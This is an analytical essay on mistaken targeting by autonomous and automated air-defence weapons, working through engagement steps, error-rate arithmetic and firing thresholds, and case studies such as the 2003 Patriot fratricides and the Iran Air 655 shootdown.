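# Mistaken targets and excessive force in autonomous weapons: error rates, overkill and retaliation

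## The steps of an automated engagement and the argument to be tested

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. In the 1980s the US Army introduced Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, and the US Navy introduced Aegis, a similar system for ships. Both have a mode in which the computer fires without waiting for a person. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces the technology to a 1943 torpedo that steered itself towards the sound of German submarines. Work is a former US deputy secretary of defense and argues for improving these weapons, which matters when weighing his figures. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still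 disagree about how to define them.

One worry about autonomous weapons is that a machine will mistake a harmless approaching aircraft or ship for an attack and fire, perhaps many times, and that the side that lost it will retaliate. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, comes closest to stating this worry in full. Whether the worry is sound depends on what happens between the first radar detection and the last missile launch.

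### One aircraft, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a coastal missile battery equipped like a Patriot unit faces an aircraft coming in from the sea that nobody told the crew to expect. The aircraft is a passenger plane off its route. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, lists the next steps as surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Much of this needs no human action. According to an older handbook, the U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2*, the Patriot radar detects, classifies, identifies and tracks targets, and then guides the missile.

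Detection means only that a sensor has picked up an object of possible military interest. The radar can miss the plane or register a flock of birds as one. People influence this step beforehand by deciding where the radar points and when it transmits. Transmitting reveals the radar's position, so the manual describes waiting until the last moment to transmit as a way to survive, but a crew that waits has less time to identify the aircraft.

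The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a record of the plane's position, speed and course, and later attaches an identity to it. The computer can swap the identities of two aircraft when they cross, or show one plane as two when two radars disagree slightly about its position. A crew can check its tracks against those of neighbouring units if the radios and data links work.

The next step matters most for the passenger plane, and the manual divides it into three tasks. Classification determines the type of object, such as a cruise missile. Identification determines whether it is friendly or hostile. Discrimination separates real objects from decoys, and military objects from the rest. The computer uses the object's speed, height, course and reply to IFF (identification friend or foe, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer). A missing reply is weak evidence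 of hostility, because a friendly aircraft with a broken set will not answer either, and an airliner has no military code to answer with. People write the rules for weighing these signs beforehand, and during an engagement they can call the aircraft by radio or ask headquarters. Misidentification, the assigning of a wrong identity to an object or person, can occur at this step. It includes false alarms, in which a harmless object is classed as a threat, and missed threats, in which a real threat is classed as harmless.

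Suppose the plane is now labelled "hostile". In threat evaluation, the software works out what the plane is heading for, and where and when it would strike. Weapons assignment then pairs the plane with a launcher, though a person may overrule the pairing. The manual defines threat evaluation as finding the intended target *of the threat*, so this step takes the plane's hostility as given. The software can predict a point and time of arrival for any aircraft flying towards a coast. On a screen, those predictions can look like confirmation that the plane is hostile, but they add no information about who is flying it.

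A commander with engagement authority then decides whether to fire, and the manual calls for delegating that authority to the lowest level possible. How much a person must do depends on how the computer has classified the target. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, a precaution against shooting down allied planes, as happened in 2003. Against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on a radar's own transmissions), the crew can choose the mode and typically uses automatic. The protection for aircraft therefore depends on the classification step. If the computer has classed the passenger plane as an anti-radiation missile, the rule that a person must decide about aircraft no longer covers it.

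Both crews and software fire when the estimated probability that an object is hostile exceeds some threshold, even if nobody has written the number down. Raising the threshold spares more passengers but lets more attackers through, and how severe this tradeoff is depends on what share of the objects in the sky are hostile.

Someone also has to choose how many missiles to fire. The manual names four methods of fire. In shoot-look-shoot, the battery fires once, checks the result and fires again if needed. In shoot-new target-shoot, it fires once and turns to the next threat without checking. A ripple sends two or more shots at preset intervals, and a salvo sends several at one target before anyone knows the result of the first. Planners choose among these methods to meet a statistical goal, such as letting fewer than 10 percent of attackers through, and the operation plan may already prescribe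 the method. Planners may therefore have set the number of missiles fired at the passenger plane before it took off, with a real attacker in mind. Firing too many missiles is a separate error from misidentifying the target, and it can happen even when the identification is correct.

People have less control after a missile is launched. A Patriot missile may need support from the ground radar in flight, and a crew could in principle use that link to intervene. A Stinger, a small shoulder-fired missile, guides itself, so a gunner who recognizes an airliner only after firing cannot stop it. The missile may also miss, or its warhead may fail.

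The last step is damage assessment, the judgment of whether the target has been destroyed. A mistake here can leave an attacker flying or send more missiles at a wreck. The manual defines this step as analyzing how effective the engagement was and whether to engage again. That definition does not require anyone to recheck the target's identity.

### Weapons that fire and software that advises

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides whether to attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares these systems with autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake in a decision-support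 system does harm only if a person acts on it. An autonomous weapon acts when the attack takes place, while a decision-support system may help draw up the target list beforehand and assess the damage afterwards. Neither needs artificial intelligence, and some writers count the landmine as an autonomous weapon.

The coastal battery can be either. In manual mode a person fires on the computer's advice, and in automatic mode the computer fires. Blanchard and Bruun make the same point about Patriot. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator watches and can override it. The United States does not forbid such weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous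 Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a "human in the loop" requirement that American policy does not contain.

A weapon's owner may not let it do everything it can, and what the owner allows is harder to observe than what the weapon can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. The drone can run a whole mission itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. A United Nations report of 2021 described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it was acting on its own, which the manufacturer disputes. The wording of the Pentagon's directive may also change, since a White House memorandum of mid-2026 gave the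 department 90 days to review and update it.

The battery also differs from weapons that search for targets, several of which Work describes. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. An experimental flying weapon called LOCAAS could search 62 square miles for missile launchers that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared it would attack the wrong objects, especially as the search grew wider or longer.

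A defensive system has the opposite difficulty, because the object approaches it within a limited space and leaves little time to respond. American policy has treated that case more leniently. In the 2012 version of its directive, the Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, but never to select people as targets. Under the 2023 version, according to Breaking Defense, systems that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt from senior review if they fire only at equipment. The worry about approaching objects fits these defensive systems best. However, much of the recent evidence on machine error concerns decision-support systems that pick out people and buildings on the ground, where nothing is approaching and an officer usually has more time to think than an incoming missile would allow. Applying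 error rates from one setting to the other therefore requires justification.

### Four ways to hit the wrong thing

If the battery's crew shoots down the passenger plane believing it is a bomber, the missile has gone where the crew sent it, and the mistake is a misidentification. If the crew fires at a real bomber and the missile hits a village, that is a miss. If the launcher fires because of a software fault, that is a malfunction. If the crew knows the aircraft is a passenger plane and shoots it down because an order has closed the airspace, the crew has identified it correctly but deliberately attacked a wrongly chosen target.

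Misses and misidentifications need different remedies. According to Work, half the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the aim point, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less. Better guidance has greatly reduced misses, but it doesn't correct misidentifications, and it makes a misidentified plane more likely to be hit. Work also cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces to misidentification, mostly by human operators. He takes this as a reason to have machines do more of the identifying. The figure shows that people often misidentify targets, but it cannot show that machines would do so less often.

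Official counts tend to group different kinds of error together. The 2012 directive's list of what can lead to "unintended engagements", quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, poor communications and enemy cyber attacks, so a count of these engagements can't be used as a count of misidentifications. The wreckage may not show which kind of error occurred either. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school next to an Iranian naval base at Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A school beside a base could be hit by a bomb that missed the base, or by an accurate bomb sent there because of a wrong entry on a target list.

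### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the worry comes to this:

1. Machines will misjudge some approaching objects.
2. The response to a misjudged object will often exceed what any threat required.
3. The side that is hit will read the attack as deliberate and retaliate.
4. Automation makes the exchange faster or larger than people would have made it.

Any one of these can hold while the next fails, and they call for different evidence.

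Premise 1, as worded, is hardly in doubt. Measuring how often such errors occur requires knowing what every object the system saw really was, including the harmless ones it left alone. This information can be obtained in tests, but mostly not in war. An accident inquiry can establish how one error went uncaught, but it can't show how often such errors occur because it begins with an aircraft that was shot down.

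Premise 2 contains a trap. Any missile at all is more than a passenger plane required, so if harmlessness settles the matter, the premise follows from the first and adds nothing. It becomes a separate claim only when the yardstick is the force needed to stop the attacker that the crew or computer took the plane for. Firing records bear on that: how many missiles, how far apart, and whether the target was already falling. A battery that fires one missile at an airliner has made a terrible mistake without satisfying premise 2. Scharre's extreme case would satisfy it easily, an autonomous weapon that goes on attacking wrong targets until its magazine is empty. (Whether force is disproportionate in law is a further question with its own tests.)

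Premise 3 is about governments rather than machines, so radar data cannot test it. The evidence has to come from what leaders said and did after real incidents, or from wargames and experiments in which people decide how to respond to an attack that might have been an accident. The premise applies only if the victim has both the means and the wish to retaliate, which rules out most fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own side or an ally). It does not depend on premise 2, because a single missile is enough to kill everyone on an airliner.

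Premise 4 is a comparison, so evidence about machines alone cannot establish it. Ideally, we would have records of how quickly human crews and automated batteries fired, and how many shots, when facing the same threats. Scharre instead supports the premise by reasoning about how complex systems fail. The damage a failing weapon can do grows with the time before a person can correct it, and a flaw in one weapon may exist in every other weapon of the same type. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it does not rest on measured rates, and he grants that people make deadly errors too. Bloomberg's reporters read the revised US targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon has not released. According to NDTV's account of their report, the doctrine predicts that artificial intelligence will shorten the time from sensor to shot and raise the tempo of operations. A Pentagon official replied that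 a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A prediction in a doctrine is weak evidence about speed and no evidence about the size of the response. On size, Work predicts the reverse of the premise, because weapons able to coordinate with one another will let attackers fire smaller salvos. If something similar held for defence, an automated battery might fire one missile within seconds where a frightened crew would have taken a minute and fired four, and premise 4 would then hold for speed but fail for size.

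## How to read an error rate

A published error rate may count false alarms or missed threats, and may divide them by any of several totals. The same record of events can give one battery an error rate of 2 percent by one method and 68 percent by another.

### A thousand tracks

Suppose the coastal battery follows 1,000 tracks over some weeks, and ten of them are attackers. The software raises an alarm, meaning that it classes the track as a threat, for 95 percent of the attackers and for 2 percent of the harmless aircraft. On average, the result looks like this:

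| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

The table yields four rates:

- Sensitivity is the share of real threats that raise an alarm: 9.5 / 10 = 95 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that raise an alarm: 19.8 / 990 = 2 percent.
- The base rate is the share of all objects that really are threats: 10 / 1,000 = 1 percent.
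- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right: 9.5 / 29.3 = about 32 percent.

The last of these follows from the other three. With s for sensitivity, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate,

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

About two alarms in three are false, even though the software classes 98 percent of all tracks correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the software identifies attackers, because software that never raised an alarm would class about 99 percent of the tracks correctly and let every attacker through.

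The 2 percent is the chance that a harmless aircraft sets off an alarm. The chance that an alarm is false is much higher, at 68 percent, because there are 990 harmless aircraft and only ten attackers. If half the tracks were hostile, as might happen in a mass attack, the same software would produce 475 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 98 percent of its alarms would be right. With one hostile track in ten, 84 percent would be right, and with no attackers, every alarm would be false. A crew that learns to trust its alarms during a raid may therefore find that most of them are false when attackers are rare.

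*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how selective an alarm must be when real threats are rare. The paper is about software that US courts use to predict violent reoffending, but the same mathematics applies here. It measures selectivity by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. The battery's ratio is 47.5. At a base rate of 1 percent, the ratio must be 99 for half of the alarms to be right, and 891 for 90 percent to be right. To reach 891 without losing sensitivity, the battery would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent. The formula also applies to human judgment, so a person replacing the software would have to meet the same requirement.

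Demonstrating such a low rate also takes a lot of testing. By a common rule of thumb, a tester who sees no false alarms among n harmless objects can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 harmless objects without a false alarm.

### Where to set the firing threshold

Suppose the battery's owner lowers the firing threshold, so that the software raises an alarm on weaker evidence. Sensitivity rises to 99 percent and the false-alarm rate to 5 percent. The thousand tracks now produce 9.9 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones, so only about 17 percent of alarms are correct.

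The best place for the threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, C_F the cost of hitting something harmless, and C_M the cost of a missed threat, each measured against having acted correctly on the same object. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_M. Firing is the cheaper choice when p × C_M is larger than (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to:

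fire when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classification in general. In one of its examples, a bank acts rationally when it refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it much more than an annoyed customer.

If a missed threat is judged nine times as bad as a mistaken shot, the threshold for firing is a 1 in 10 chance that the track is hostile. The battery should then fire at tracks that have a 15 percent chance of being hostile, and in 85 of every 100 such cases it will hit something harmless. These false engagements follow from the decision about how to weigh the two errors, and they can happen without any malfunction. Investigators who look only for a broken part or a careless operator will not find the cause.

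The rule applies to each track separately, whereas positive predictive value is an average over all alarms, so confusing the two can make a bad threshold look acceptable. When the owner lowers the threshold, the additional alarms consist of 0.4 attackers and 29.7 harmless aircraft. Only 1.3 percent of these additional alarms are right, far below the required 10 percent, even though 17 percent of all alarms are right. Firing on the additional aircraft would make sense only if missing a threat were at least 74 times as bad as firing by mistake.

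The harm from each kind of error also varies from one object to the next, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold. If a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 80 percent, by the calculation in *Classifier Calibration* (2021). That might suit a large, slow aircraft that could be carrying passengers, while 10 percent might be enough for a small, fast object heading for a crowded barracks. A risk of retaliation increases C_F, which also raises the threshold.

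Legal scholars disagree about whether weighing harms is enough to decide how certain a soldier must be before attacking. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects that pure balancing would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably civilians. A 10 percent threshold would allow this. He proposes that a soldier must at least reasonably believe that the target is a combatant. Weighing harms can raise this minimum but not lower it. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, roughly a probability above 50 percent.

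The law sets no minimum percentage of certainty for an attack. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. However, *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) argues from state practice that some doubt does not always rule out an attack, and it declines to name a percentage. A minimum of 50 percent would forbid the nine-to-one rule, but people disagree about it mainly because it would also let through some attackers that the battery could have stopped.

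### When the stated confidence is wrong

The firing rule uses a probability, but the software may produce a score that only looks like one. Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that one in ten tracks scored at 10 percent is hostile. If only 2 percent of those tracks are hostile, a battery that fires at a score of 10 percent is acting as though a missed threat were 49 times as bad as a mistaken shot, whatever its commanders intended. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type, tend to give scores too close to 0 or 1, even though they usually rank cases in the right order.

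Good calibration does not make a system useful. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that assigns every case the same score. Software that rated each of the thousand tracks at 1 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help distinguish hostile tracks from the rest. A system also doesn't need good calibration everywhere. If it reports 99 percent for tracks that are hostile 60 percent of the time, a battery with a 10 percent threshold still makes the right decision, because both figures are above the threshold.

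Engineers can often fix calibration by rescaling the scores, but Pollanen proves that rescaling cannot make the software better at telling hostile tracks from harmless ones. Rescaling keeps the tracks in the same order, so it adds no new combinations of sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Telling them apart better requires new information, such as data from another sensor, or better use of the existing information.

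A score that is well calibrated in the laboratory can also be badly wrong in the field. Developers of medical software often train it on more balanced samples than doctors meet in practice, according to Flores and colleagues. If developers did the same for the battery, with equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, a score of 90 percent would mean odds of 9 to 1 that a track was hostile in the training data. In the coastal sky, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 99 before looking at any evidence. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the old odds by the change in the base-rate odds. This gives 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, or a probability of about 8 percent, so a track that the software rates at 90 percent would fall below a firing threshold of 10 percent.

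This correction works only if the mix of objects has changed but the objects themselves have not. Flores and colleagues think that assumption holds in many clinical settings, where a disease produces the same signs whether it is common or rare. In war, the enemy has good reason to change how its weapons appear, for example by flying attack drones along airline routes. Schmitt and Schauss observe that methods of defeating sensors, some quite simple, have kept pace with the sensors. Harmless traffic changes too, because airlines reroute planes around a war. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate may then both shift, and no formula can recover the new values from the old test.

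### Two checks with the same flaw

Requiring two checks to agree before the battery fires can reduce false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly classes 2 percent of harmless aircraft as hostile, and their errors are independent. Both then err on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent, of harmless aircraft. Among the 990 harmless tracks, that is 0.4 false alarms instead of 19.8. If each check has a sensitivity of 95 percent, the battery stops about 9 of the ten attackers instead of 9.5, but about 96 percent of the aircraft it fires at are hostile, compared with 32 percent with one check.

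All of that gain depends on independence. If both checks treat the same missing IFF reply as proof of hostility, they will be wrong about the same aircraft, and both will err 2 percent of the time. In general,

chance that both err = chance that the first errs × chance that the second errs when the first has erred

The last term matters most, and testing the second check alone does not reveal it. If a machine and an officer each misjudge 2 percent of harmless aircraft when working alone, but the officer accepts half of the machine's false alarms, together they misjudge 1 percent. That is 25 times the 0.04 percent expected if their errors were independent.

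*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) recommends drawing on diverse sources of information. Training can make a crew's judgement less independent of the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the US Army, describes an organisational culture that taught Patriot crews to trust the system without question. If a crew trained this way agrees with an alarm, their agreement adds little evidence that the alarm is correct. Agreement from a neighbouring battery also adds little if it runs the same software on the same data.

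### Separating human from machine error

In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) argues that human and machine targeting errors cannot be cleanly separated. She is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who expects autonomous weapons to identify targets more accurately because they lack human biases and emotions. Bo points out that armed forces mostly use people and software together. Engineers and the workers who label training data shape what the software does, and officers then make decisions influenced by its output. A mistaken attack is therefore likely to result from a series of linked errors. She adds that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no human benchmark against which to compare a machine's error rate.

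This account is persuasive for a single accident. If the software labels a passenger plane hostile and an officer approves the shot within seconds, a correct label or a refusal by the officer would have saved the plane. Each error then explains the whole loss, so it makes no sense to assign 60 percent of it to one and 40 percent to the other. Hawley's review supports her with a real case. He traces the mistakes of Patriot operators in Iraq in 2003 to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

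The argument is weaker when applied to error rates, because a tester can use them to compare arrangements without assigning blame. The tester could show the same thousand recorded tracks to software alone, to a crew alone and to a crew using the software, and count the false alarms and missed threats each time. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) reports an experiment of this kind, in which people searched images for armed individuals with and without detection software. With the software, they raised fewer false alarms, but the number of targets they missed by never looking at them did not fall significantly.

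Bo could accept all this, since she wants more attention to how people and machines work together. But if she is right, an error rate measured on software alone cannot be applied to a crew that uses the software. Her argument also gives reason to doubt the label "human error". Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties that attributed the vast majority to human error, including mistaking civilians for combatants. Like an accident inquiry, the analysis cannot show how often such errors occur. Some of the mistakes also involve equipment. Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to see a coloured marking on a hospital. Calling an attack on that hospital a human error rather than a sensor error is largely a matter of convention.

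### Questions to ask of a published figure

A reader first needs to know what the errors are a share of. In the original example, the battery misidentifies 2 percent of harmless objects, and 68 percent of its alarms are false. If the crew rejects half of the false alarms and fires on everything else, 51 percent of its engagements are mistaken. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 percent would make a weapon unlawfully indiscriminate, which can't be answered without knowing what the rate is a percentage of.

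Real figures differ just as widely. According to Hawley, two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in Iraq in 2003, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so the error rate per observation would be far lower. A rate per strike is different again, because a strike can kill bystanders near a correctly identified target.

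It also matters who established the ground truth, meaning what each object or person really was. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq. According to Just Security, they found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The coalition's rate was therefore less than one strike in 150. Neither number is a misidentification rate, since some of the dead were near a legitimate target. An armed force that assesses its strikes using the same intelligence that selected the targets will tend to find few errors, because any flaw in that intelligence also affects the assessment.

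A useful test report gives the base rate, the firing threshold and the time operators had to decide. It also notes whether any of the harmless objects resembled threats and whether anyone was trying to deceive the system. Flores and colleagues warn that accuracy figures are generally not comparable without the base rate. A report that gives sensitivity should also give the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because software that raises an alarm for every object has a sensitivity of 100 percent.

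## Approaching aircraft mistaken for threats

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the batteries' computers had classified as missiles. These accidents are the closest match to premise 1, the claim that machines will misjudge some approaching objects. Several other well-known shootdowns match it less closely, because in some the machine had the right data, and in others a person made the decisive judgment with little help from a machine.

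### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

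The error came when Patriot classified the Tornado, and nothing in the Board's findings suggests that the radar measured its flight wrongly. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent into Ali Al Salem. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

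The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. According to MIT Technology Review, the Patriot display presents the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon indicates an object's class but not how narrowly the object met the criteria for that class. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence, which their rules of engagement allowed.

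Coalition aircraft used two forms of IFF, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1, and both had problems. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's set had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, but if the Tornado's set had no power, it presumably could not have answered in Mode 1 either, and the two modes were not independent checks.

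The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. Some readers have wrongly taken the word to mean that the computer was firing by itself. The Board thought that a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

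If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which might have saved the aircraft. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraq's actual weapons, and it did not teach them to recognize false alarms. The crew had only a minute to decide and did not know that the computer was likely to correct its classification.

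The Board listed eight contributory factors, and only one, the classification criteria, directly concerns what the software did. Others concern the route, which planners had drawn without considering where the Patriot batteries were, and misleading instructions about flying without IFF. Pilots had a procedure for IFF failure but could use it only if they knew the IFF had failed. The head of the RAF's Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off and that Tornado cockpits show a warning for every kind of IFF failure.

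### The American F/A-18 and the F-16

In April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Hawley, the computer had misclassified the jet as a tactical ballistic missile. This mistake is stranger than the first, because a ballistic missile climbs and falls in a steep arc that no fighter follows.

One possible explanation is that the system was producing false tracks. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an account of an investigation by CBS's *60 Minutes*, describes what the television reporter Robert Riggs saw while embedded with a Patriot battery. Operators were getting spurious targets labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. Some corresponded to nothing, and others were friendly US aircraft. One reporter's description of one battery does not establish what happened to the F/A-18. However, according to Hawley's review of old test reports, operational tests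 before the war had also shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews were not told about it in training. They continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

The published findings on the F/A-18 shootdown are much less detailed than those on the Tornado. The Defense Science Board covers both in a few lines of its public summary, and its full report is classified. The summary describes Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, but it does not state whether a person or the computer launched at the F/A-18, or how many missiles the battery fired. In the Tornado case, a crew accepted a wrong classification and fired. If the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode, the computer acted on its own mistake, and the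 accident would be a true case of an autonomous weapon attacking the wrong target.

In the third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board's one-sentence account mentions no deaths. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that the Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and that the pilot bombed a radar in response. Fighters carry receivers that warn the pilot when a missile radar is tracking them, and a pilot who gets that warning over enemy territory has an obvious reason to assume the radar is hostile. The Patriot's tracking error thus prompted the pilot's misidentification.

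All three incidents took place within about two weeks, and the investigators' explanations overlap. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, and was puzzled that the Pentagon had never fixed a weakness already seen in many training exercises. It also found that American air defences shared much less information than people assumed. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar planes could not reliably match their tracks, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

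In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skill at tracking other air traffic had atrophied. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and train them through rote drills. He quotes the Army's board of inquiry, which concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a lethal weapon.

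### The same two errors, counted three ways

Adding a count per flight to the counts per engagement and per sighting gives three rates for the Patriot record from 2003:

| Mistaken shootdowns, counted per | Errors | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement by a US Patriot unit | 2 | 11 | 18 percent |
| Flight by a coalition aircraft | 2 | about 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sighting of a friendly aircraft by a Patriot unit | 2 | millions | below 2 in a million |

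The first rate is Hawley's. The other two follow from the Defense Science Board's figures of 41,000 flights and about 60 Patriot units. All three are valid, but they measure different things. A battery commander deciding how far to trust a launch decision needs the first. The second is closer to what a pilot needs to judge the risk of a flight, although many flights never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several.

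*PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* reports a different count, with Patriot attacking friendly targets in three of the 12 times it was used. This count probably includes the F-16 incident as well as Hawley's 11 engagements. But in that incident the Patriot only tracked the F-16, and the F-16 attacked it, so two in 11 is the better count.

Even the better count is imprecise because it covers so few events. Two errors in 11 engagements are compatible with an underlying error rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent (an exact 95 percent confidence interval). This interval assumes that the engagements were independent, which is doubtful because the batteries shared software, training and a failing IFF system.

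Patriot did well at its main task. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded by a conservative standard, and the ninth probably did too. A U.S. Army statement lists all nine missiles as destroyed. The system apparently missed no threat in its assigned areas and fired at only a tiny fraction of the harmless traffic. Yet almost one engagement in five hit a friendly aircraft, because the base rate of threats was so low. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

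The coalition would have needed an error rate below 1 in 41,000 flights to expect less than one mistaken shootdown in a war of that size. By the rule of thumb for error-free tests, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 123,000 friendly flights without a mistake. Testers could perhaps reach that number by replaying recorded traffic, but hardly with live aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing IFF, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and giving operators more control over what the battery does, rather than relying on better classification alone.

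### Two airliners

The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655, the most famous by a ship with automated air defences, is poor evidence for premise 1. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the flight took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, two missiles from the ship destroyed the Airbus and killed all 290 people on board.

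Data from the ship's Aegis system, recovered by the US Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, showed that the airliner was climbing and answering IFF challenges with a civilian code. The crew in the ship's combat information centre believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. One operator had reported a military IFF code, which probably came from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Others then seem to have interpreted their screens in light of that report. The crew took the airliner's failure to answer their radio warnings as a further sign of hostility. Fogarty's team thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to distort the data unconsciously.

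Aegis had therefore measured the flight correctly, but the crew misread its data. The displays made this mistake easier because the large screens did not show altitude, and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Still, the accident is evidence about people operating a complicated machine under fire. It can't show what the ship would have done in automatic mode, because the computer would have applied rules that the same crew had set.

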